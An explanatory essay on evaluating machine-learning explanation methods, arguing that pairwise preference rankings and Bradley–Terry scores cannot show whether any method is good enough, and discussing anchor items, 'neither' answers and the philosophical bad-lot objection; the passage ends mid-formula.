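# What rankings of explanation methods can and cannot show about interpretability

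## Relative and absolute claims about explanations

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account, for a human reader, of a machine learning model's output or of some part inside the model. Such methods are needed because a large model reaches its outputs through millions or billions of small numerical operations, none of which means anything to a person on its own. A bank whose model refuses a loan, for example, cannot directly see the reasons for the refusal. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. The respondents named 40 different methods, and 44% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

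*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Somebody has to read the terms to find out whether they are understandable. For testing, interpretability is therefore how well a given reader can understand the output or part in question, and the evidence for it is what that reader can correctly say or do afterwards.

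Much of the evidence about explanation methods is comparative. Researchers show people two explanations, or score both with a metric, and report which did better. This is a relative judgement. An absolute judgement is a verdict such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", reached by comparing one explanation with a standard.

The same people can respond differently when they rate explanations than when they rank them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 participants to imagine themselves as news reporters whose AI assistant suggests headlines. Some suggestions came with reasons, and some of those reasons were deliberately false. Participants' trust averaged close to 4 on a 5-point scale when they rated responses one at a time, and the style of explanation made no significant difference. But when they ranked responses side by side, most pairs of styles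 differed significantly, and responses with false reasons did worse. The ranking alone would not show that participants also trusted the lower-ranked responses.

### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to the output, and usually displays the scores as a heatmap. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake while a heatmap highlighted the words that counted most toward a model's prediction.

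Other methods explain a decision by showing similar examples, often from the model's training data. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people a photograph of a plate of food and a simulated AI's verdict on whether its fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The explanation was four more photographs of plates that the AI supposedly treated as similar. In one case, the plate held churros with chocolate and the "similar" plates held sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so an attentive participant could see what had gone wrong.

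Language models can also state reasons in ordinary sentences. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems, each with an AI's answer. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. Others saw a summary of the trace, or an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards.

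The last kind describes features inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If one feature is active on all kinds of insults, a researcher might label it "abusive language". Guo and colleagues built a small audit in which the reader sees the most important of these features and has to decide whether the model's training data included toxic comments.

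### Liking, understanding and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, whether or not people like or understand it. Studies often measure liking, understanding, or faithfulness and draw conclusions about another of the three.

Palod and colleagues found a wide gap between how much people liked explanations and how faithful the explanations were. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The after-the-fact arguments received the most favourable responses (83%), although the model that wrote them had played no part in producing the answers. The reasoning traces received the fewest (56.5%), but traces may themselves misrepresent what a model computes, so the study did not compare a true account with a false one. The one-sided arguments also made people more willing to accept answers,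 whether correct or wrong. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60% without an explanation to 74%, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to 58%, though the second difference is too small to be reliable with 25 people in each group.

Liking is also an unreliable guide to understanding. In the food experiment, when participants had to make the fat-content decision themselves, they preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught more of its errors with the example photographs. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence to the contrary. Participants applied sets of if-then rules to the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, and the rule sets they rated harder to use were mostly the ones that took them longer. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because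 the participants were online workers who earned a higher rate of pay by finishing faster, and the changes to the rules had no significant effect on accuracy.

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) treat understanding and faithfulness as independent and argue that a useful explanation needs both "past a minimum threshold". A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion on a mammogram. It does not help a radiologist who has already found the lesion if it adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or treatment. They still regard faithfulness as usually necessary, except for users who only need to know whether to rely on a particular output.

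### Four claims a study might make

A researcher who reports that an explanation method "works" could mean any of four things:

- It is better than a rival method.
- It is better than nothing: readers do better with the explanation than with the same input and output and no explanation.
- It is good enough for a stated reader and purpose, which requires somebody to say in advance what level would suffice.
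- It is as good as possible, which requires an estimate of the best that any explanation could achieve.

Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another. A method can be good enough without being better than nothing, if readers could already do the task unaided. It can also be as good as possible but not good enough, if no one can do the task.

Testing whether an explanation is better than nothing requires a control group that receives no explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two forms of counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single changed value did not. The improvement did not mean that people could accurately reproduce the AI's decisions, so a researcher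 who needed them to do that would still have to show that the explanations were good enough.

Guo and colleagues put "better than nothing" and "as good as possible" into mathematical form. Let *B* be the average score that people reach on a decision task with the explanation, and *B₀* their average without it. The difference *B* − *B₀* is what they call the behavioural value of the explanation. For the upper limit they replace the person with an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs relate statistically to the truth and always takes the action with the highest expected score:

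*R* = E over inputs *x* of [ max over actions *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *x* ) ]

Here *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for action *a* when the truth is *s*. No reader with the same information can beat *R* on average. A program computes the explanation from the input and the model's output, so the explanation contains nothing new for the ideal reasoner. It can only help people who would otherwise miss something in the information they already have.

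This upper limit is for making good decisions, which is different from understanding the model unless the decision is about the model, as it is in the toxic-comment audit. In that audit, Guo and colleagues used a language model in place of human readers. Showing it one or two features did not improve its accuracy, but showing it five raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. This supports the claim that five features are better than nothing, but the result was still well below the upper limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a more practical benchmark, which is how well explanations written by people help other people with the same task.

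We can know that an explanation method is better than its rivals without knowing whether it is good enough to use. Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to be able to predict a model's decisions. Researchers show the officers explanations from methods A, B and C and ask which is better. The officers choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 65% of the time and A over C 80% of the time, so A ranks first. The researchers also ask the officers to predict the model's decisions on new applications. Officers with no explanation get 60% right, and the bank requires 85%. Officers with explanations written by the model's own engineers, the best anyone has produced, get 96%. All of the following results are consistent with the officers' preferences.

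| Correct with C | Correct with B | Correct with A | What holds for A besides beating B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 56% | Nothing; officers predict better without it |
| 62% | 66% | 71% | Better than nothing |
| 76% | 82% | 88% | Better than nothing, and good enough for the bank |
| 84% | 90% | 96% | Better than nothing, good enough, and level with the best known |

The table is generous to the preference study, because it assumes that the officers predict best with the explanations they like best.

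An experiment can show that real explanations work better than placebos but leave it unclear whether they work better than no explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. One group received real explanations, another received placebos that restated known facts, and a third received none. On a later test, the average error was 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with no explanation. The real explanations clearly beat the placebos (p = 0.0025), but their advantage over no explanation was inconclusive (p = 0.073). They did beat no explanation when measured by bonus pay, which treated all errors of four years or more alike (p = 0.036). Participants were equally satisfied with the real and the placebo explainer.

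In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews using four types of explanation. None of the four raised or lowered average accuracy by more than about two percentage points, but a ranking would still have put one of them first.

### Three tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three kinds by how much they involve people. In the first, experts use the explanation in their real work. In the second, ordinary participants do simplified tasks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list three tests of this kind. In the third, researchers use no participants and compute a proxy, such as the explanation's length.

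In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and must pick the one of higher quality. The test can support "better than a rival" but, by itself, none of the other three claims, because people cannot reject both explanations and the resulting scale has no zero point. A researcher could enter a blank explanation as a competitor, but would learn only whether people like having an explanation more than having none. Pinto and Paquette consider forced choice a rough measure of plausibility, the fit between an explanation and a reader's intuitions, and not a measure of understanding or faithfulness.

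In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire with both tests for a model that detects students who game a tutoring program instead of learning from it. Participants study the patterns the model checks for. In some questions they predict whether it would flag a given sequence of five actions, and in others they pick the one edit that would reverse its classification.

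Because these tasks have right answers, either can address all four claims, but each claim needs a different comparison. To show that a method is better than a rival, the researcher needs to test the rival too, and to show that it is better than nothing, they need a group that gets no explanations. Showing that it is good enough requires a minimum score for a specific kind of reader, and showing that it is as good as possible requires an estimate of the best attainable score.

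The claims then hold for the task that people performed, and may not hold for others. Lage and colleagues found that the same kinds of complexity slowed people down across their tasks, but absolute performance differed. People were slower and less accurate at judging the effect of a changed input than at predicting an output. An explanation that is good enough for prediction may therefore be inadequate for working out what to change. Pinto and Paquette add that if a model is simple enough, people can pass either test by applying its parameters mechanically, without knowing what the model is for.

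Buçinca and colleagues also object that a prediction task forces people to attend to explanations they might ignore at work. Their participants preferred the example photographs when predicting the AI's verdict, but preferred the ingredient lists when making the decision themselves. If the stated purpose of an explanation is better diagnosis, the evidence that it is "good enough" has to come from doctors making diagnoses.

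### How often researchers test with people

Most papers on explanation methods include no test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and preprints and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 included one, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

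The figure is almost certainly too low. The search used phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of work. It would also have missed any experiment that the abstract did not mention. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues found a figure of about 11% among 617 papers at three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They had a language model answer fixed questions about what each paper claims to do, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. For related papers in 2025, the figures were 19% at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% at ACL, a conference on language processing. Reading the papers instead of searching abstracts probably accounts for much of the gap with Suh and colleagues, and the choice of venues may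 explain some of the rest. Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that 74% of the papers at the three machine learning conferences compared their work with existing methods, so papers routinely make such comparisons even without involving human readers.

Researchers can also ask uninformative questions in human studies. Among the 128 papers, Suh and colleagues often found that participants had only said whether an explanation was "explainable", or had chosen between the new method and a plainly worse baseline, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

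## How pairwise choices become a ranking, and why it has no zero point

Researchers can turn many pairwise choices into a ranking of methods. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) did this for six explanation methods, using participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed an input, the class a neural network had assigned it, and explanations from two randomly selected methods. Participants had to pick the explanation that better explained the prediction.

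Each of the study's four parts used a different kind of input: small photographs of objects such as ships and aeroplanes, positive or negative tweets, one-second recordings of spoken words, and electrocardiogram (ECG) traces of heartbeats.

Five of the methods mark parts of the input that mattered to the prediction. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ use the network's internals to calculate how strongly the output depends on each pixel or region. LIME and SHAP need only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME changes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, while SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the parts. Anchor looks for an if-then rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the prediction. The sixth method shows the training examples that produce the most similar activity in a late layer of the network. Jeyakumar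 and colleagues wrote their own program for it because they could find no public version. They also tuned the methods to show each at its best.

Jeyakumar and colleagues discarded answers from participants who finished too quickly or failed a fifth of the check questions, which asked whether the participant agreed with the network's prediction. This left 4,970 answers from 455 people, or about 11 each. The table gives each method's win rate, which is how often participants chose it when it was one of the two options. A dash means they did not test the method on that kind of input.

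| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

The 95% margins of error range from 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points, so the order of Grad-CAM++ and saliency maps for spoken words is uncertain, but the top-ranked methods clearly lead. People without training in machine learning mostly prefer similar examples for photographs, spoken words and heartbeats, and they prefer LIME for tweets.

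Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against concluding that any of the methods is "inherently superior", but they later conclude that showing people training data is "an effective means of justifying complex model predictions". This claim is absolute, but their participants only said which of two explanations was better. The closest the paper comes to an absolute judgement is the researchers' own impression that bad sets of examples were rare for photographs, spoken words and heartbeats, but the examples for tweets could look unrelated.

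Participants could express a clear preference without understanding what they were looking at. Jeyakumar and colleagues thought the average participant was unlikely to understand an ECG trace, so they made the check question for heartbeats easier. It gave the correct label and asked whether the network's prediction was right, so participants only had to compare two labels. They still chose similar examples 84.8% of the time, with a margin of error as small as for photographs. One plausible reason is that anyone can see when two traces have the same shape, and the examples often matched the original trace down to the noise in the signal. The participants were lay people, and cardiologists might have chosen differently.

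People can also dislike a faithful explanation. A heatmap might highlight the sky around an aeroplane because the network relies on the sky, when a person would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that this made the highlighting methods less popular. People also can't notice some faults from a single run. LIME won for tweets, although it can give a different explanation each time someone runs it on the same tweet.

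The win rates also cannot show whether the methods are good or bad as a group. Every comparison gives one method a win and another a loss, so if all methods appear equally often, their win rates must average 50%. Each column of the table averages 50%, apart from rounding. The average would stay the same if all six methods became much better or much worse.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A method's win rate depends on which methods it is compared with. Jeyakumar and colleagues addressed this by comparing every pair of methods equally often, but many studies compare some pairs more often than others or leave some out. A method compared mostly with weak ones then looks better than it is.

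The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each method *i* a score *sᵢ*. It assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one method beats the other:

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for a difference of 0, and it approaches 100% for large positive differences and 0% for large negative ones. Dividing the probability that *i* wins by the probability that *j* wins gives the odds, which are e^(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*). Taking the logarithm leaves a simple equation:

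log [ P(*i* beats *j*) / P(*j* beats *i*) ] = *sᵢ* − *sⱼ*

The left-hand side is called the log-odds that *i* beats *j*. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The imaginary loan officers of the previous section fit this model well. Their 70% preference for A over B puts A's score 0.85 above B's, and their 65% preference for B over C puts B's score 0.62 above C's. A's score is therefore 1.47 above C's, so the model predicts that A beats C 81% of the time, close to the actual 80%. Real judges are not always so consistent, and a single score per method is sometimes too simple to describe their choices.

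Researchers have good reasons to fit scores to comparisons instead of asking for ratings. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies that use such comparisons, points out that people interpret the numbers on a rating scale differently. One participant's "4 out of 5" may express the same opinion as another's "3 out of 5". Asking which of two items is better avoids this problem because participants don't have to use numbers.

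Jeyakumar and colleagues reported win rates and did not fit Bradley–Terry scores, but win rates are enough to calculate those scores when every pair is compared equally often. The table below shows two sets of scores for the tweets, one with an average of 0 and the other with a minimum of 0.

| Method | Win rate for tweets | Score, if the average is 0 | Score, if the lowest is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
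| LIME | 70.4% | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| SHAP | 59.9% | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Similar examples | 43.7% | −0.20 | 0.62 |
| Anchor | 25.8% | −0.82 | 0 |

Both sets of scores are correct. LIME is 0.36 above SHAP in both, so both predict that LIME beats SHAP 59% of the time. The negative score for similar examples means only that they scored below the average of these four methods, not that people disliked them. The minus sign disappears if the analyst sets the zero low enough.

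### Why more data cannot supply the zero point

The freedom to move the zero follows directly from the formula. Take any set of scores and add the same constant *c* to all of them, so that each *sᵢ* becomes *sᵢ* + *c*. The difference between two scores is now

(*sᵢ* + *c*) − (*sⱼ* + *c*) = *sᵢ* − *sⱼ*

which is what it was before. The predicted win rate for every pair depends only on this difference, so no prediction changes. The observed choices are therefore exactly as probable under the new scores as under the old ones. This is true of ten choices and of ten million. More data make the distances between methods more precise, but they carry no information about *c*.

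The constant is the only thing the comparisons do not determine. Suppose two sets of scores, *s* and *t*, predict the same win rate for every pair. Then *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* = *tᵢ* − *tⱼ*, which rearranges to *tᵢ* − *sᵢ* = *tⱼ* − *sⱼ*. The difference between the two sets is the same for every method, so one set is the other plus a constant. If researchers knew the true level of one method, they could calculate the level of all the others.

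An example shows how much can depend on the missing constant. If methods A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. Suppose judges also see each explanation on its own and accept it with probability σ(*s*), so they accept an explanation with a score of 0 half the time. The next table shows how often they would accept each method's explanations with the original scores, with 3 added to every score, and with 3 subtracted.

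| Method | Accepted at original score | Accepted at score + 3 | Accepted at score − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| B | 62.2% | 97.1% | 7.6% |
| C | 50.0% | 95.3% | 4.7% |

With 3 added, judges accept each of the three methods more than 95% of the time, and a developer could reasonably use even the worst one. With 3 subtracted, they accept each method less than 12% of the time, and the developer should use none of them. A preference study would produce the same win rates in all three cases, and A would come first each time.

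Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, describes the same problem in a family of models that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927, before the Bradley–Terry model. In these models, the value a person places on an option varies randomly from one judgement to the next, and the person chooses whichever option has the higher value. Only the sign of the difference affects the choice, so a constant added to every value cancels out. The choices don't determine the unit of measurement either, because doubling every value along with its random variation would leave all the signs unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model sets the unit by fixing the amount of random variation in advance, but this doesn't set the zero.

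### Large ratios and shifting levels

Researchers often report e^*s* instead of *s*, and the results can sound absolute. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) asked 145 people to choose one painting from each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 abstract paintings. The choices fitted the Bradley–Terry model well. Kattner and Gast gave the least popular painting an arbitrary value of 1, which put the most popular at 16.58. They describe people's liking for the most popular painting as more than 16 times stronger than for the least popular.

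A ratio of 16.58 means that people would pick the most popular painting over the least popular about 94% of the time (16.58 divided by 17.58). It does not show that people liked either one. Participants had also rated each painting separately from −10 ("totally dislike") to 10 ("totally like"), with 0 as neutral. The least popular painting averaged −3.13 and the most popular 3.40, so people mildly disliked one and mildly liked the other. The ratio could have been the same if everybody had loved all twenty paintings. By the same calculation, LIME scores 4.5 times as high as Anchor for tweets, but both could still be useless.

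In a second experiment by Kattner and Gast, about 100 participants rated 20 photographs of faces, compared them in pairs, and then rated them again. The average rating rose from −0.38, slightly below neutral, to 1.47, clearly above it. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.97, so a ranking of the faces would have shown almost no change. Ratings of the paintings rose as well, and Kattner and Gast suggest that people may have come to like them through repeated exposure. Participants might also have started using the rating scale differently, a problem that comparisons are supposed to avoid.

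Levels can also differ between people. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) discusses personality questionnaires in which people choose between statements about themselves. If researchers count how often a person picks statements of each kind, everyone has the same average across all traits. The counts can show that someone is more extraverted than emotionally stable, but not that one person is more extraverted than another. Similarly, a judge who finds all six explanation methods clear can give the same answers as one who finds all six baffling.

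Designers of personality tests have a reason to accept this loss. A job applicant who must choose between statements cannot claim every good quality, so the answers may be harder to fake. Similarly, a judge who must choose between explanations cannot give them all high marks out of politeness, but also cannot fail them all.

### Bundles and ratings

*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) explains that comparisons of any kind can show that a person judges one item more positively than another, but not whether either item is attractive. The article presents three methods that may find the scale's zero point, or origin. Any method that succeeds must add a judgement in which the constant *c* does not cancel.

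One way to set a zero point, which Böckenholt traces to work by Thurstone and Jones in 1957, is to have people compare bundles of options as well as single ones. Suppose participants choose between explanation A alone and explanations A and B together, and a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' values. The difference between the two offers is then the value of B, so if people prefer A alone, B's value must be below zero. Adding a constant to every explanation's score would now change the prediction, so the data can rule out such a shift. The two offers must differ in size, because the constant cancels again if people choose between A with B and C with D.

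This method may work better for gifts than for explanations. Two gifts together are usually worth about the sum of their separate values, but a second heatmap adds little if it highlights the same pixels as the first, even if it would be good on its own. The method's zero is the point at which an extra explanation adds nothing, so an explanation can be well above zero and still not be good enough for a bank or a hospital.

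Ratings are another way to fix the zero. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024) used comparisons to measure how strongly pictures affected people, and also collected direct ratings. The bottom of the rating scale had a definite meaning, such as that the picture evoked no pleasure. The study then rescaled and shifted each participant's comparison scores to match the range of that participant's ratings. The comparisons still determined the spacing of the pictures, and the ratings determined only how far the weakest picture was from zero. Any error in that distance was likely to be small, because almost every set included a picture that evoked hardly any emotion.

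Explanation methods lack this advantage because nobody knows in advance that the worst method in a study is close to the acceptability threshold, so the ratings may have to establish a large distance between them. Where the threshold falls can also depend on when people give the ratings. Kattner and Gast fitted a curve that predicts a face's rating from its score in the comparisons, where scores ran from 1 to 25.6. The curve crosses neutral at a score of 3.9 for ratings that participants gave before the comparisons, and at 2.5 for ratings from other participants, who gave them only afterwards. A face with a score of 3 would therefore count as slightly disliked on the first set of ratings and slightly liked on the second.

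### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the same gap in inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Here an "explanation" is a hypothesis about the world, such as a theory in physics, and it is judged by whether it is true.

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen objected that the rule can only select among hypotheses already proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely to be true than false. Comparing it with its rivals can show that it is the most likely of the group, but not that it is likely. To conclude that, we would need a prior reason to think the group probably contains the true hypothesis.

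In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén describes someone who hears scratching and little feet in the wall and whose cheese disappears. They think of only three hypotheses: someone is playing an elaborate prank, they are hallucinating and losing their memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very improbable, because the person has not thought of a mouse.

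Van Fraassen also considered the reply that scientists have to choose some theory to work with, and that their choices show what they believe. His answer applies to studies that force participants to choose. Circumstances can force us to act on the best available option, but not to believe that it is good. He imagines a princess who must open one of several doors, with tigers behind all but one. If there are n doors, her choice shows that she thought this one had at least a 1/n chance of being safe. If there might be a tiger behind every door, her choice does not show even that. A participant who has to choose between two heatmaps is in a similar position, since both might be useless.

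Even a clear favourite can be more likely to lose than to win. Van Fraassen describes a race in which he thinks the winner will probably be one of the first six horses, and that No. 1 is the best of these. He may still decline to predict that No. 1 will win. If No. 1 has a 30% chance and no other horse has more than 15%, it is at least twice as likely to win as any other horse, but it still has a 70% chance of losing.

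### Lipton's reply

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, agreed that a bare comparison would be too weak for many purposes. He compared believing the best available theory to believing that Jones will win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to cure the patient, not just that other drugs are less likely to. But Lipton denied that scientists who can rank theories reliably are ever limited to bare comparisons, and gave two arguments.

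One argument is that scientists can compare a theory with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so they do not have to think of every possible rival. If they can reliably tell which is more likely, they have made an absolute judgement.

This works because exactly one of a theory and its negation is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. If the theory is more likely than its negation, its probability must be above one half. The fixed total is a reference point that an ordinary ranking lacks, and it lets us learn something absolute from the comparison.

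Dellsén objects that a negation is usually not an explanation that can be ranked. If you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, the obvious hypothesis is a burglary. Its negation, that there was no burglary, doesn't explain any of this evidence, so the burglary hypothesis automatically ranks higher when we compare the two as explanations. The same would be true of any other hypothesis that explained the evidence at all, even a far-fetched one.

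The objection is even stronger for explanation methods. The negation of "this heatmap is acceptable" is "this heatmap is not acceptable", which is a verdict, so researchers can't show it as a second heatmap. Two rival heatmaps can both be bad, so they are not like a theory and its negation. Participants could say whether they agree with the verdict, but that would already be an absolute judgement, and the ranking would add nothing to it.

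Lipton's other argument is about the theories scientists already accept, which they use to rank new ones. If these background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. But the background theories won earlier rankings. So scientists who rank reliably must have a history of proposing theories that are at least roughly true, and the lot they choose from cannot always be bad.

Dellsén replies that "reliable" has two meanings here. Scientists may reliably rank theories by how well their evidence supports them, but they can do this even if their background theories are false, because evidence can mislead. Geologists, for example, once correctly judged that their evidence favored fixed continents over continental drift, though drift was closer to the truth. Or scientists may reliably rank theories by how close they are to the truth. This does require true background theories,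 but no one has grounds to assume that scientists can do it.

Even if Lipton is right about science, his argument does not apply to studies of explanation methods. A judge who reliably picks the more faithful of two explanations must know something about the model, but that knowledge need not come from the explanations in the study. An engineer who built the model could correctly rank ten explanations and consider all ten worthless. Lipton's argument depends on scientists using the theories they ranked highest in the past to judge new ones, but the methods that win a preference study do not become part of what judges know about the next model.

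Other philosophers have accepted that the simple rule needs something more. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen himself, say in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that it needs the extra premise that no explanation we have failed to think of is as good as the best one we have. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's arguments unconvincing but also rejects van Fraassen's, because he thinks comparison with rivals is not what justifies belief in an explanation. Davey (2024) argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection defeats only careless versions of the rule. He would allow people to apply it only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations.

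Lipton suggests that a more accurate name for the rule would be "Inference to the Best Explanation if the Best is Sufficiently Good". This is the right condition for explanation methods too, but ranking the methods doesn't show whether the best one is sufficiently good, so someone has to find that out another way.

### Anchor items

Lipton was right that a comparison can give absolute information when researchers know something about one of the items. In a preference study, they can include an anchor item for this purpose, an explanation whose quality they know from other evidence.

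Suppose again that method A scores 0.5 above B, and B scores 0.5 above C. Researchers have also shown another explanation, the anchor, on its own to similar judges, who accepted it half the time. Since σ(0) is 50%, the anchor has a score of 0. The researchers now add it to the comparisons. If participants choose A over the anchor 98% of the time, A's score is about 4, and judges would accept all three methods more than 95% of the time. If participants choose A over the anchor only 12% of the time, A's score is about −2, and judges would accept none of the three more than 12% of the time. Adding this one explanation is enough to distinguish the two cases, even though the order of A, B and C is the same in both.

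An anchor is useful only if there is good evidence about how often judges would accept it. If they would accept it 62% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, its true score is 0.5 instead of 0, and the scores of A, B and C are all 0.5 too low. In the pessimistic case, the true acceptance rate for A is then 18% instead of 12%. Further comparisons cannot correct this error, because it affects every method equally. Researchers have to collect more evidence about the anchor itself, from the same kind of reader and for the same purpose as in their study, because an explanation that satisfies engineers may be a poor anchor for a study of patients.

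An anchor should also be close enough to the other methods to win some comparisons and lose some. If participants choose A over the anchor in all 100 comparisons, the data show that A is much better but set no upper limit on the distance between them, so A's position is known only roughly.

The order alone sometimes shows whether a method is acceptable. If people prefer method A to an anchor they already find acceptable, A should be acceptable too. If A loses to an anchor they find unacceptable, A is also unacceptable. But the order doesn't settle the question when A beats an unacceptable anchor or loses to an acceptable one. The answer then depends on the size of the difference, and we have to assume that the model describes that size correctly.

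This also assumes that people prefer one explanation to another for the same reasons that they accept or reject it. They might choose A over the anchor because A is more colourful, but find A unhelpful when they see it on its own. In the headline experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the rankings and ratings did not match. Researchers who use an anchor can check the assumption by asking some participants to accept or reject A on its own, then comparing the acceptance rate with the one predicted from the scores.

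A random explanation, which contains no information about the model, can serve as an anchor that marks the level a useful method has to exceed. An explanation that readers have found just good enough for their work marks the threshold of acceptability. The best explanation experts can write indicates how much room for improvement is left. Jeyakumar and colleagues included none of these anchors. Their participants chose explanations that showed similar examples over five other methods in 89.6% of comparisons, but nobody had established whether any of those five was good enough to use.

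Researchers who have no suitable anchor can let participants answer "neither". Each participant's own threshold then acts as an additional item in the comparison, and an explanation is chosen only if it ranks above both that threshold and the other explanation.

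## What changes when judges may answer "neither"

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give a simple model of how people judge when they can reject both options. They wrote it for chatbot answers, but it fits explanations just as well. Let *q*(A) and *q*(B) be the quality of the two explanations as the judge perceives it, and let *r* be the acceptability threshold, the lowest quality the judge would accept. The judge answers "neither" if

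max( *q*(A), *q*(B) ) < *r*

and otherwise chooses the better explanation. The rule only has to check the better one, because if that one falls below *r*, so does the other. Suppose *r* is 5 on a ten-point scale. A judge who sees explanations of quality 3 and 4 rejects both, although under forced preference the same judge would have chosen the 4. If the qualities are 4 and 6, the judge chooses the 6 either way.

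When judges may answer "neither", a vote for A shows that they found A acceptable, which a forced choice between A and B can't show. It doesn't show whether B was acceptable too. Suppose judges choose A on 50 inputs, choose B on 20 and reject both on 30. A was then acceptable on 50 to 70 inputs and B on 20 to 70, because each may also have been acceptable where the other won.

The share of "neither" answers also depends on how much the two methods' failures overlap. Suppose each method fails on half of the inputs. Judges will answer "neither" half the time if both methods fail on the same inputs, a quarter of the time if their failures are independent, and never if each method fails only where the other succeeds.

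### How the winner can change

Offering "neither" can reverse the order of two methods even if the judges' opinions stay the same. Suppose a judge compares methods A and B on 100 inputs. On 40 of them, A's explanation has a quality of 8 and B's has 4. On the other 60, A's has 2 and B's has 3. Under forced preference, B wins 60 to 40. If the judge may answer "neither" and does so whenever both explanations fall below 5, A wins 40 to 0, because all 60 of B's wins came from choices between two bad explanations.

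The result depends on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | Votes for A | Votes for B | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A lenient judge therefore ranks B first, a stricter one ranks A first, and a very strict one gives no ranking at all.

A's win rate under forced preference is an average over two groups of inputs:

(share of inputs with an acceptable explanation × A's win rate on them) + (share with none × A's win rate on them)

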